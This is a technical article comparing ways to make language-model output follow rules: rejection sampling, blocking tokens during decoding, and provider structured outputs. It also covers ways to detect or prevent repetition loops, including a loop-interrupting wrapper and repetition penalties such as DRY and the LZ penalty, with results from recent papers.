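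The calculation assumes that a bad token is an isolated accident. But often the earlier text has made a good continuation unlikely, and then redrawing the latest token can produce text that obeys the rule but is a poor answer.

### Why rejecting whole answers can be more accurate

Rejection sampling draws complete answers and discards the invalid ones, so it takes the whole answer into account. Suppose the first token is A or B with equal probability, and 10% of the model's answers are valid after A and 90% after B. Out of 100 draws, the wrapper would accept on average 5 answers that start with A and 45 that start with B, so A begins 10% of accepted answers.

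Blocking gives a different result. Both A and B can still lead to a valid answer, so the software allows both and draws A half the time. It then blocks the invalid continuations, so every answer is valid, but 50% of them start with A.

For a valid answer *w* with original probability *P*(*w*), the two methods give

rejection: *P*(*w*) / *P*(valid)

blocking: *P*(*w*) / (*Z*₁ · *Z*₂ · *Z*₃ · …)

where each *Z* is the total probability of the allowed tokens at one step. Rejection divides every valid answer by the same number, so their relative probabilities stay as the model had them. Blocking divides by a smaller number when the answer passed through places where the model wanted to do something forbidden, and so it favours exactly those answers. In the example, it multiplies the probability of valid answers after A by 10 and of those after B by only 1.1.

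Blocking tokens during decoding can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. *Sketch-Guided Constrained Decoding for Boosting Blackbox Large Language Models without Logit Access* (Geng, Döner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has to name the museum holding the Mona Lisa, using a fixed list that includes "Louvre Museum" and "Musée d'Orsay". The model generates "Musée" as the start of "Musée du Louvre", but the software blocks "du Louvre" because that form isn't on the list. The model can then only finish with "Musée d'Orsay", which is on the list but is the wrong museum. Rejection sampling would discard "Musée du Louvre" and try again from the start, where the model could produce "Louvre Museum".

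Blocking can also lead to a dead end. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule that no word may exceed five letters. A model can follow this rule up to "a 30-yr fixed mortg" and then have no sensible way to continue.

In *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B turn 1,034 questions into database queries. Blocking illegal tokens during decoding produced a query with the right result 52.5% of the time. Plain rejection sampling, which a wrapper can do, reached 57.6% and needed about two draws per question.

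Rejection is exact only with respect to the model and the test. If the model names Sydney as the capital of Australia, a format check will not correct the error, and any faulty answers the monitor passes will remain in the results.

### Reducing the cost of rejection

*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* introduces CARS, which keeps the accuracy of rejection sampling but uses each draw to improve later ones. Whenever the model writes an answer, valid or not, CARS records every token that would have broken the rules at each position. It adds the forbidden beginnings these tokens would create to a tree and removes their probability from later draws.

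For any beginning *u*, let *s*(*u*) be the probability that the model's continuation avoids everything the software has recorded so far. The software then draws the next token *a* with probability

*P*(*a* after *u*) · *s*(*u* followed by *a*) / *s*(*u*)

Once the software has found every invalid answer in the A and B example, *s* is 0.1 after A, 0.9 after B and 0.5 at the start. A's probability is then 0.5 · 0.1 / 0.5 = 10%, the correct value. Until then, the software draws A too often, and rejection removes the excess. The accepted answers therefore have exactly the right probabilities from the first one onward.

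Recording the neighbouring mistakes makes a large difference. In one example, the model must write sums such as 1+0+1 but writes "0++". Recording only that beginning removes 9% of the probability from later draws, while recording all the illegal tokens along the way removes about 64%.

| Task | Plain rejection | CARS | Blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws per database query | 2.06 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
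| Draws for 100 valid molecules | 793 | 183 | 100 |
| Draws for 100 valid XML files | Not reached in 2,000 | 440 | not given |

CARS answered 57.8% of the database questions correctly, which is within the margin of error of plain rejection's score. CARS does less well when faults appear only late in the text, because each failed draw then rules out very little. If a rule concerns the twentieth token, for example, a failed draw rules out just one of a huge number of possible beginnings.

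Lipkin and colleagues' adaptive weighted rejection sampling works on single tokens and corrects the distortion afterwards. The software draws a token and checks only that one, rather than the whole vocabulary, which often exceeds 100,000 tokens. If the token is invalid, the software removes it and draws again. Without this removal, finding a valid token would take an average of 1/*Z* draws, where *Z* is the probability that a drawn token is valid, so the method is fast when the model already tends to follow the rule.

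After finding a valid token, the software continues drawing until it finds a second one, and uses the rejections to estimate *Z*:

estimate = (1 − *ψ*) / (*n* + 1)

*ψ* is the total probability of the tokens rejected before the first valid one, and *n* is the number of rejections in both rounds. Suppose the only invalid token has probability 0.3, so *Z* is 0.7. The estimate is 1 if neither round draws that token (49% of the time), 0.5 if only the second does (21%), and 0.35 if the first does (30%). The average is 0.49 + 0.105 + 0.105 = 0.7, which equals *Z*.

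The software writes several partial answers in parallel and weights each one by its estimates. It periodically drops answers with low weights and copies those with high weights, a technique called sequential Monte Carlo. In the A and B example, answers after A would get a weight of about 0.1 and those after B about 0.9, which brings A's share back toward 10%. The correction is approximate when the number of partial answers is limited.

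The next table compares this with drawing ten complete answers and discarding the invalid ones, which a wrapper could do. All results are for versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Task | No rule enforced | Blocking | Ten whole answers, invalid ones discarded | Weighted method, five partial answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 53.0% | 56.9% | 60.0% | 60.8% |
| JSON documents | 68.3% | 78.1% | 84.5% | 90.3% |
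| Planning goals | 3.2% | 18.0% | 20.5% | 52.8% |
| Matching a text pattern | 57.0% | 99.3% | 78.1% | 99.0% |

On database queries, the wrapper's method was about as accurate as the weighted one and took half the time. It did much worse than the weighted method on planning goals, because the model seldom wrote a valid goal and ten draws often weren't enough to get one. The check for that task also relied on a known correct plan, which a real application might not have.

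Both methods need the next-token probabilities and control over which token the model continues with. A service that lists the top five candidates at each step provides only some of those probabilities and no control over the choice.

A wrapper can still use filters learned from a model's failures. In *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*, Kim, Berg-KirkPatrick and D'Antoni (2026) had GPT-5.4 mini examine a model's failed outputs and write small programs, or filters, that recognise typical mistakes from the text so far. One filter for TypeScript code catches attempts to change a value declared as constant. The filters for Qwen2.5-1.5B caught 99.3% of its faulty TypeScript answers. Kim and colleagues combined the filters with CARS, but the filters need only the text, so a wrapper could use them to cancel a bad answer early and restart.

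The filters depend closely on the model. Those for Gemma 3 12B caught only 4% of its TypeScript errors. In another programming task, filters caught an average of 69% of the errors made by the model they came from and 24% of those made by other models. An operator who changed models would have to create new filters.

### What a wrapper could do with unlimited calls

Rejection can do more than enforce a yes-or-no rule. Suppose a score *r*(*y*) rates each complete answer *y*, and the operator wants better answers to appear more often without losing the model's usual variety. One common target is

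new probability of *y* ∝ *P*(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*) / *β*)

where a smaller *β* favours high scores more strongly. If no score can exceed *r*max, the wrapper can reach this target exactly. It draws an answer, accepts it with probability

exp((*r*(*y*) − *r*max) / *β*)

and otherwise draws another. The chance of drawing and accepting *y* is then *P*(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*)/*β*) times a factor that is the same for every answer, which is the target. Without an upper limit on the score, the acceptance probability could exceed 1 and the method would fail. Best-of-*n* selection also favours high scores, but with a fixed number of calls it doesn't produce this distribution exactly.

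The average number of calls is at most exp((*r*max − *r*min)/*β*). With scores between 0 and 1 and *β* = 0.25, the limit is 55 calls. If half the model's answers score 1 and the rest score 0, the wrapper needs about two calls on average and returns an answer that scores 1 98% of the time. If only one answer in a thousand scores 1, it needs about 52 calls and returns such an answer only 5% of the time. Raising that rate to 50% requires a *β* of about 0.145 and an average of 500 calls.

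If a program can score the finished text against a goal, a wrapper can often reach that goal too, but at a higher cost than a change inside decoding. The cost becomes prohibitive when the model almost never produces the wanted output. If one 500-token answer in a million is valid, finding it takes 500 million output tokens on average. At Anthropic's price of $20 per million for Claude Opus 5.5, that costs $10,000, before counting the input and any hidden reasoning. Blocking invalid tokens during decoding produces a valid answer in one pass, though the answer may not be a good one, since the model gave it such a low probability.

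If top-k or top-p sampling removes a token that the answer needs, that answer has probability zero, and the wrapper cannot get it by making more calls. It has to change the prompt instead, which changes the token probabilities.

Exact methods inside decoding also have trouble producing rare outputs. In one test by Parys and colleagues, which asked for database test files, neither CARS nor plain rejection got 100 valid files from the Qwen models in 2,000 draws. Only methods that accept some distortion can produce such outputs with little computation.

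### Substitutes on a closed API

Providers run one of these interventions, structured outputs, for their customers. The operator sends a schema that specifies the fields and types the answer must contain, and the provider blocks tokens that would violate it. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* describes the feature as constrained decoding that makes retries for schema violations unnecessary. The feature covers models from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Fable 5.1, but not those on Amazon's newer Bedrock service. A related setting, strict tool use, guarantees the form of tool calls. Anthropic recommends it to operators who previously forced a tool call to get valid JSON.

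The guarantee has exceptions. OpenAI warns that an answer may not match the schema if the model refuses or reaches its length limit, so the wrapper still has to check why the response ended. Both providers support only part of the JSON Schema language, and a rule such as "the return date must follow the departure date" will probably need a separate check. The first request with a new schema can also take longer.

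A schema can also list permitted values, which gives the operator a limited way to block words. If a travel application accepts only the cities in its database, the schema can list them, and the model can't return any other city. But Sydney would be on that list, so {"capital": "Sydney"} would pass. If the wrapper has established that Sydney is wrong, it can remove Sydney from the list and resend the request. Including a value such as "not found" would give the model an option when no other value fits, and might prevent errors like the Musée d'Orsay one.

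When OpenAI introduced the feature in 2024, the developer Simon Willison quoted Ted Sanders of OpenAI, who wrote that failures under these constraints are rarer but more catastrophic because a confused model can get stuck in a loop of technically valid output. A format check would not detect such a loop until the answer ended.

Before providers offered this widely, Geng and colleagues proposed another substitute. A strong model behind an API writes a draft, and a small model on the operator's own hardware rewrites it with illegal tokens blocked. They tested this on extracting facts from text, using only names from a catalogue of 1.5 million entries. On one of their two test sets, GPT-4's F1 score rose from 45.2 to 52.4 when Llama 2 7B rewrote its drafts. On the other, it rose from 43.6 to 46.1. There, the rewrites contained more correct facts, but a larger share of the facts they contained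 were wrong.

Where the researchers had access to the logits, direct blocking worked better than rewriting. On the first set, Llama 2 70B scored 29.4 alone, 43.6 with the small model rewriting its drafts, and 55.8 with blocking applied to its output. The rewriting model can also add mistakes. When it corrected GPT-4's diagrams of sentence structure, the share with valid structure rose from 86.0% to 92.5%, but the share that left out words from the sentence rose from 2.3% to 6.0%.

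These models are now old, and a provider's structured outputs are simpler to use for ordinary formats. The rewriting method could still help with rules that a provider's schema can't express, such as limiting output to entries in a very large catalogue or following the grammar of an unusual programming language. The operator would need to compare the rewritten text with the draft, because the content may have changed even if the format is valid.

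## How do the two approaches compare on repetition loops?

Repetition loops allow a direct comparison, because a wrapper can detect a loop in the text and a provider can act on it token by token. Loops also waste computing time, because a looping model never produces its end marker and the answer grows until it reaches the length limit. *DharmaOCR* (Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) studied small models that transcribe scanned documents and found that, in some cases, one looping request nearly doubled the computing time a server needed for a whole group of requests.

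### Why models start to loop

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave nine open-weight reasoning models 60 problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They sampled 20 answers per problem at each of six temperatures, and counted an answer as looping if the same 30-token sequence appeared in it at least 20 times. All the models looped at low temperatures, and they looped less as the temperature rose. The table gives four of the rates at temperature 0.

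| Model | Answers that looped |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 37% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| QwQ-32B, the model OpenThinker3 learned from | 4% |

OpenThinker3's developers trained it to imitate QwQ's answers. If it had learned to do so perfectly, it would loop no more often than QwQ, but it loops more, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that imperfect learning is a major cause of looping. OpenThinker3-1.5B also looped more on harder problems, in 51% of its answers to the 20 hardest and 13% of those to the 20 easiest.

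They propose two ways in which imperfect learning could cause loops. The first involves a step that is hard to learn next to one that is easy. Suppose the training examples take the correct next step 70% of the time and go back to restate something 30% of the time. If the model can't tell which of five possible steps is correct, it spreads the 70% over all five and gives each 14%. Restating is easy to learn and keeps its 30%. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely option, so the model restates, arrives at the same choice and restates again. In general this happens when

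(1 − *p*) / *n* < *p*

where *p* is the probability of the easy step and *n* is the number of steps the model can't tell apart.

To test this, they trained a small model on a puzzle with these proportions, where one of five paths led to the goal. At temperature 0 it solved 5.5% of the puzzles, below the 20% expected from guessing, because it kept returning to the start.

In the second mechanism, the model makes the same small error each time it reaches a similar point. In another version of the puzzle, the paths in the training examples were chosen at random from the five, with a restart after each wrong one. The trained model gave some paths slightly higher probability than others, and its most likely path stayed the same on 80% of consecutive visits. At temperature 0 it solved only 44% of the puzzles. Every higher temperature tested raised this to about 99%.

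Raising the temperature therefore worked well when the errors were small. When the correct step was hard to learn, a higher temperature shortened the loops but left the model inefficient. In one version of the first puzzle, the model took 67 steps on average at temperature 1, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. For this reason, Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap. Taehyun Kim later pointed out a mistake in how they had trained the puzzle models. Retraining the models changed some details but not the main conclusions, and the mistake did not affect the tests on existing models.

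### How repetition reinforces itself

After a model has repeated a sentence a few times, it becomes more likely to repeat it again. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, measured this in eleven open-weight models with up to 9 billion parameters. They put up to 200 copies of a sentence in the text and recorded the probability of each token that would continue the repetition.

The chance that a loop continues for another copy is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in that copy. If a sentence has 12 tokens and each has a probability of 0.98, the model completes another copy 78% of the time and ten more copies 9% of the time. At 0.999 per token, it completes ten more copies 89% of the time.

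Top-p sampling can keep a repetition loop from ending. With top-p at 0.9, the software drops every other token once the most likely one reaches a probability of 0.9. If this happens at every position in the repeated sentence, the loop continues to the length limit unless the probabilities fall again. Chen and Wang call this a lock. Half of the sentences locked after 5 to 71 copies, depending on the model.

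Turning off top-p removes the locks but few of the long loops. At a temperature of 0.6 without top-p, Qwen3-4B looped to the length limit in 53 of 360 answers, compared with 59 at its recommended settings. Without top-p, the chance of escaping a loop was above zero but too small to matter within 3,000 tokens.

Loops were also more common in structured text than in ordinary prose. At the models' usual settings, Qwen3-4B looped in 21% of answers that contained JSON, tables, lists or similar formats, and in 0% of ordinary prose answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rates were 16% and 7%.

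### A wrapper that interrupts loops

A wrapper can detect a loop by checking whether the latest words repeat the words just before them. The procedure below applies a rule from Chen and Wang to words instead of tokens. It detects a loop when a span of at least 4 words appears at least 5 times in a row and the copies total at least 60 words.

```
find_loop(text):
    for n = 4 to 400:
        c = number of back-to-back copies of the last n words
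        if c >= 5 and n * c >= 60:
            return the position where the first copy begins
    return none

answer(request):
    kept = ""
    for call = 1 to 3:
        if call == 3: kept = ""
        new = ""
        looped = false
        for each piece in stream(request, kept):
            new = new + piece
            start = find_loop(kept + new)
            if start is not none:
                cancel the stream
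                kept = last full sentence before start, and all before it
                looped = true
                stop reading
        if not looped and the answer ended normally:
            return kept + new
        if not looped:
            return "incomplete", the stop reason, kept + new
    return "incomplete", "repetition", kept
```

When *kept* is empty, *stream* sends only the original request. Otherwise it adds a user message that quotes the kept text, with an instruction to continue from there.

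Suppose a user asks a travel assistant to plan two days in Canberra for $400 and to show its working. The model writes 90 sensible words, ending with a hotel at $310 and museum tours at $120. It has to find something cheaper, but it keeps repeating the 12-word sentence "The total is over budget, so I will check the hotel price."

| Words received | Copies at the end | What the wrapper does |
|---|---|---|
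| 90 | 0 | Keeps reading |
| 102 | 1 | Keeps reading |
| 138 | 4 (48 words) | Keeps reading |
| 150 | 5 (60 words) | Cancels the stream and keeps the first 90 words |

The wrapper can detect a loop without finding where the repeated sentence begins, because in a 12-word loop the last 12 words match the 12 before them wherever the latest piece of the stream ends. Loops shorter than four words also trigger the rule, since several copies of a short loop form a longer repeating sequence.

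With a limit of 3,000 words, stopping here avoids generating up to 2,850 words, as long as the provider stops the model when the wrapper disconnects. A user who sees text as it arrives would see all five copies unless the wrapper pauses the display at the second copy and resumes it if the repetition ends.

The second call continues from the 90 good words. This is cheaper than starting again, but those words still contain a plan that costs $430, and the model may start repeating itself at the same point. The third call therefore drops them and starts from the original request. If that call also loops, the wrapper returns the text it has and marks it as incomplete because of repetition, so that a user doesn't mistake 90 words of an unfinished plan for a complete answer. The wrapper should also keep the repeated text out of the conversation history, where it would make further repetition more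 likely.

The procedure works only on visible text, and the loops that Pipis and colleagues studied were in the models' reasoning, which most leading APIs now hide. For hidden loops, the wrapper can set a length limit and a maximum wait for the first visible word, but exceeding these limits doesn't show whether the model was looping or working on a hard problem.

### Repetition that isn't a fault

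Good answers can contain exact repetition. In code, an empty game board may be ten identical rows of ten zeros, and the rule above would stop the answer at about the sixth row. A timetable with the same entry every day, a song with a chorus, or a line repeated eight times at the user's request could also trigger it.

A stricter rule reduces these false alarms. Chen and Wang checked how often, in structured answers with no detected loop, the same run of tokens had already led to the same next token several times. This test is looser than requiring consecutive copies, so it flags more text.

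| Rule | Qwen3-4B answers flagged | Llama 3.1 8B answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Same 24 tokens, two earlier occurrences | 37.9% | 18.9% |
| Same 24 tokens, four earlier occurrences | 14.4% | 13.2% |
| Same 48 tokens, four earlier occurrences | 6.7% | 6.0% |

A stricter rule also finds fewer loops. Of 1,780 answers generated at the usual settings, 309 had at least three consecutive copies covering at least 30 tokens, and 169 of those had at least ten copies covering at least 150 tokens. Some of the 140 answers that met only the looser rule may have contained harmless repetition or loops that ended without help, but nobody labelled them.

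The wrapper can wait for more repetition before raising an alarm and still catch most real loops, since they usually continue. At 80 tokens a second, requiring 300 repeated tokens instead of 60 delays the alarm by three seconds. An operator could use the higher threshold inside code and tables and the lower one in prose. If the user asked for a fixed number of rows or copies, the wrapper can wait until the answer exceeds that number.

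### Loops with small changes

A model can also get stuck without repeating itself exactly. If the travel assistant writes "Check 7:" before one copy and "Check 8:" before the next, no two copies are identical, so the exact rule misses the loop.

*EMO* (Xia, Tang and Deng, 2026) includes a check for such cases because Llama models sometimes used up their whole token limit on loops during tests of another method. The check combines a detector for exact cycles of 10 to 30 tokens with a test of how much new material the text contains. The novelty test starts after 4,000 tokens, divides the latest 600 tokens into three windows of 200, and compares each window with a 400-token baseline. If fewer than 10% of the tokens in every window are new, the software stops the answer.

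In the numbered loop, each copy has about 14 tokens, so a 200-token window contains about 14 copies. Only the number in each copy is new, so about 14 of the 200 tokens (7%) are new. If the next two windows have a similar share of new tokens, the test stops the answer. Ordinary reasoning introduces new numbers, names and operations more often than this.

On a calibration set, the detector caught 97% of the looping answers and stopped none of the normal ones. It also made the MATH-500 tests about 12 times faster. These results are encouraging, but the developers probably chose the thresholds on the same calibration set, and they don't give its size. If the set had 100 normal answers, a detector that wrongly stops 3% of normal answers on average would still have about a 5% chance of stopping none. The tests covered mathematics and science questions, so they may not show how the detector handles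 other normal output, such as a long table with only a few different values, which would look much like a loop.

A wrapper could run the same test on visible text, since the test doesn't need logits. The 4,000-token minimum suits long reasoning but is too high for most chat answers. An operator who lowered it would have to measure the false alarms again.

### Repeated tool calls

An agent can loop without repeating any text within a single answer. Suppose the travel assistant searches for hotels in Canberra under $80, gets no results, and sends the same search two more times. Each search arrives in a separate response, so a detector that reads one stream at a time misses the loop. Chen and Wang cite separate research on small agents that repeat a tool call immediately after it fails.

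The wrapper can use the same method with whole calls in place of words. It records each call's tool, arguments and result, ignoring differences such as spacing or the order of fields. It then checks whether the most recent sequence of one to five calls has occurred three times in a row. It checks sequences as well as single calls because an agent may alternate between two searches that both fail.

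The comparison should include the call's result because repeating a call can be useful. An agent that checks whether a payment has cleared may get "pending" several times before the answer changes. For tools that check a status, the wrapper can require a pause between calls and set a time limit. It should be much stricter with tools that change something, since even a second identical request to book a room may be a costly mistake.

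When the wrapper detects a loop, it can block the next identical call and return a message instead, such as "The search has found nothing three times and needs a higher price limit." The earlier calls should stay in the history if they had effects outside the conversation.

### When retrying works

Three attempts nearly solve the problem when each call loops with probability 0.3, because three independent calls all loop only 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time. They help little when the probability is 0.95, because all three still loop 0.95³ = 86% of the time.

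Interruption still reduces waste in the second case. If the wrapper stops each looping call after 150 words, a request wastes about 400 words on average, compared with about 8,100 if each call runs to 3,000.

The calls may also be far from independent. At temperature 0, the same request produces nearly the same answer each time. At a loop rate of 51%, three identical calls would therefore all loop on about 51% of prompts, rather than the 13% expected if the calls were independent. The operator should change something between calls, such as the prompt, the effort setting or the model.

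### Penalties inside decoding

The provider can make the next repetition less likely before the model writes it. A repetition penalty takes the logits of tokens already used, divides the positive ones by a fixed number, and multiplies the negative ones by the same number. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the logit of every token that has appeared, and a frequency penalty subtracts an amount for each time the token has appeared.

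These penalties apply to single tokens, wherever they appeared. The Lempel-Ziv (LZ) penalty from Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025), in *Lempel-Ziv Penalty*, looks at repeated sequences. It borrows from a compression method that replaces repeated text with a short pointer to an earlier copy. A token that continues a repeated sequence adds almost nothing to the compressed length, while a new token adds a lot. The software adds *α* times this extra length, in bits, to each logit:

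- log₂ *V*, if the token does not appear in the recent window
- log₂ *δ*, if it last appeared *δ* tokens ago but does not extend a repeated sequence
- log₂(1 + (*d* − *l* − 1)/(*l* · *d*)) − 1, if it extends a match of *l* tokens that began *d* tokens ago

*V* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. When *V* is 128,000, the value runs from about −1 for a token that continues a long loop to 17 for a new one. Ginart and colleagues set *α* to 0.15, so the penalty can favour a new token over one that continues a loop by up to 0.15 × 18 = 2.7.

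Suppose that in the fifth copy of the travel assistant's sentence, the token that continues the loop has a logit 2 points higher than that of a new token that would start a cheaper plan, and that this gap grows to 8 by the 51st copy. The table shows the gap after each penalty. At temperature 0, the loop continues if the gap is positive.

| Penalty | Fifth copy | 51st copy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 8.0 |
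| Repetition penalty of 1.1 (logits 5 and 3, later 11 and 3) | 1.5 | 7.0 |
| Presence penalty of 1 | 1.0 | 7.0 |
| Frequency penalty of 0.3 | 0.8 | −7.0 |
| LZ penalty | −0.7 | 5.3 |

The frequency penalty is the only one here that can break an old loop, because it keeps growing. But it also grows for tokens that every answer needs, so after 100 sentences it has lowered a full stop's score by 30 points. When Ginart and colleagues used this setting with QwQ-32B, the model repeated one token until the penalty ruled it out, then began repeating another. Chen and Wang found that a weaker frequency penalty of 0.1 left few long loops, but the share of requested items that Llama 3.1 8B produced fell from 66% to 43%.

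The LZ penalty has to work early, before the gap exceeds 2.7, and it seems to do so. On difficult science and mathematics questions, QwQ-32B and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had practically no loops with the LZ penalty, even at temperature 0, and their accuracy didn't drop. Repetition penalties left loops in up to about 4% of answers at low temperatures. The LZ penalty slowed a 32-billion-parameter model by only 0.03%. Ginart and colleagues expect it to work less well when a user asks for repetition.

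### DRY and its blind spot

DRY, short for "Don't Repeat Yourself", penalises a token only if it would extend a sequence that has already appeared. Several programs for running open-weight models include it. Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, define it as

new logit = old logit − *λ* · *β*^(*n* − *L*)

Here *n* is the number of most recent tokens that match an earlier passage that was followed by the candidate token. The penalty applies only if *n* is at least *L*. Common settings are *λ* = 0.8, *β* = 1.75 and *L* = 2. The second copy of the travel assistant's sentence goes as follows, assuming one token per word and no punctuation.

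| Written so far in the second copy | Next word in the loop | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The total | is | 0.8 |
| The total is | over | 1.4 |
| The total is over | budget | 2.5 |
| The total is over budget | so | 4.3 |
| The total is over budget so | I | 7.5 |
| The total is over budget so I | will | 13.1 |

DRY would probably stop the repetition before the end of the second copy, while the wrapper does not act until the fifth. DRY also keeps the good text and needs no further API call.

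Weidmann and colleagues tested DRY with nine kinds of prompts on three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They measured how often a new token extended a match of at least four tokens.

| Method | Tokens that extended a match |
|---|---|
| None | 12.4% |
| Random changes to logits, as frequent as DRY's | 12.1% |
| Presence penalty | 11.2% |
| Frequency penalty | 9.7% |
| Repetition penalty | 8.3% |
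| DRY | 6.5% |
| Complete block on repeated sequences | 4.3% |

The measure also counts ordinary reuse of short phrases, so it is only a rough guide to loops. Human judges compared 600 pairs of answers and found DRY better than no penalty at avoiding loops in 48% of comparisons and worse in 7%. They also preferred DRY's formatting to a repetition penalty's in 64% of comparisons, because the repetition penalty often broke lists and speaker names.

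DRY protects formatting with "sequence breakers", by default the newline, colon, quotation mark and asterisk. It never penalises these tokens, and the count of matching tokens starts again after each one. Chen and Wang show that this leaves a blind spot. If the longest stretch without a breaker has *g* tokens, the penalty can never exceed

*λ* · *β*^(*g* − 1 − *L*)

and is zero if *g* is *L* or less. Suppose the assistant's loop consists of the lines "Total: over budget" and "Next: check the hotel price". The longest stretch has four tokens, so the penalty stays at or below 1.4 however many copies the model writes. The wrapper's detector ignores breakers and would stop this eight-word loop at the eighth copy.

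To test the blind spot, Chen and Wang inserted a colon into sentences every few tokens. Of the loops that had locked under top-p, 61% stayed locked under DRY when there was a colon after every six tokens, but only 0.2% did when there was one after every eight. When they used semicolons, which are not breakers, none stayed locked. In free writing by six models, all 199 loops that survived DRY had stretches of seven tokens or fewer between breakers.

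Removing the breakers stopped the loops but cut the share of valid JSON from 31% to 18% with Qwen3-4B and from 27% to 11% with Llama 3.1 8B. Chen and Wang's alternative counts how many times the same 24 tokens have preceded the same next token, regardless of breakers. The penalty starts at 0.8 on the second earlier occurrence and triples with each later one. The table shows results for 1,800 structured answers from five models, along with accuracy on MATH-500 for two of them.

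| Method | Answers with a loop | Loops that reached the limit | MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | MATH-500, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 348 | 319 | 83.0% | 50.2% |
| DRY | 167 | 150 | 68.8% | 38.8% |
| DRY and the count penalty | 34 | 0 | 69.4% | 39.4% |
| Count penalty alone | 92 | 1 | 83.2% | 49.2% |

DRY greatly reduces accuracy because mathematical working constantly reuses expressions, and DRY penalises repeated sequences from the third token onward. In one case, Qwen correctly derived (a + 5)(b + 2) but answered (a + 5)(a + 2). Weidmann and colleagues found no such loss with Llama 3 70B on GSM8K, but that model is much larger and the problems are easier. DRY also prevents copying that the user asked for, and success on such tasks fell from over 90% to about 10%.

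The count penalty alone looks like the better choice for reasoning, though it still disrupts about half of requested copying. When Chen and Wang added it to DRY, loops in structured text typically ended after five or six copies, about where the wrapper's rule ends them. The wrapper's interruptions, by contrast, leave the wording of a non-looping answer unchanged. If the wrapper stops a good table by mistake, it can resume or resend it, whereas a penalty may change a number in the table without any sign.

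### The problem that caused the loop

Neither approach gives the travel assistant a cheaper plan. DRY might change the repeated sentence to "The cost is above the limit, and the hotel price needs checking", and the assistant could keep rewording it for pages. In Chen and Wang's tests, Qwen3-4B failed 85 MATH-500 problems with DRY that it had solved without it, running out of tokens on 58 of them. When they added the count penalty to DRY, repetitive answers became less common overall, but the share of Qwen3-4B's structured answers that had mostly near-identical lines and no exact loop rose from 8.9% to 12.2%.

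Pipis and colleagues describe a similar failure in reasoning. OpenThinker3-1.5B had to count the eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. It repeatedly made the same error, reached a contradiction and started again. A wrapper that removed the repeated attempts would return the model to the point where it makes that error.

In another problem, the model got stuck repeating how to put two letters in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues gave the text from just before the loop to QwQ-32B, which continued without looping and made substantial progress, even at temperature 0. A wrapper can similarly send the kept text to a stronger model, or it can supply the missing step, such as a list of hotels under $280 from the operator's database.

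Training can make a model less likely to loop. Cardoso and colleagues trained their document models to prefer good transcriptions over looping ones, which lowered loop rates by up to 88%. Their two final models looped on 0.4% and 0.2% of the test pages. An operator can train an open-weight model this way, but usually has to wait for the provider to train a closed one.
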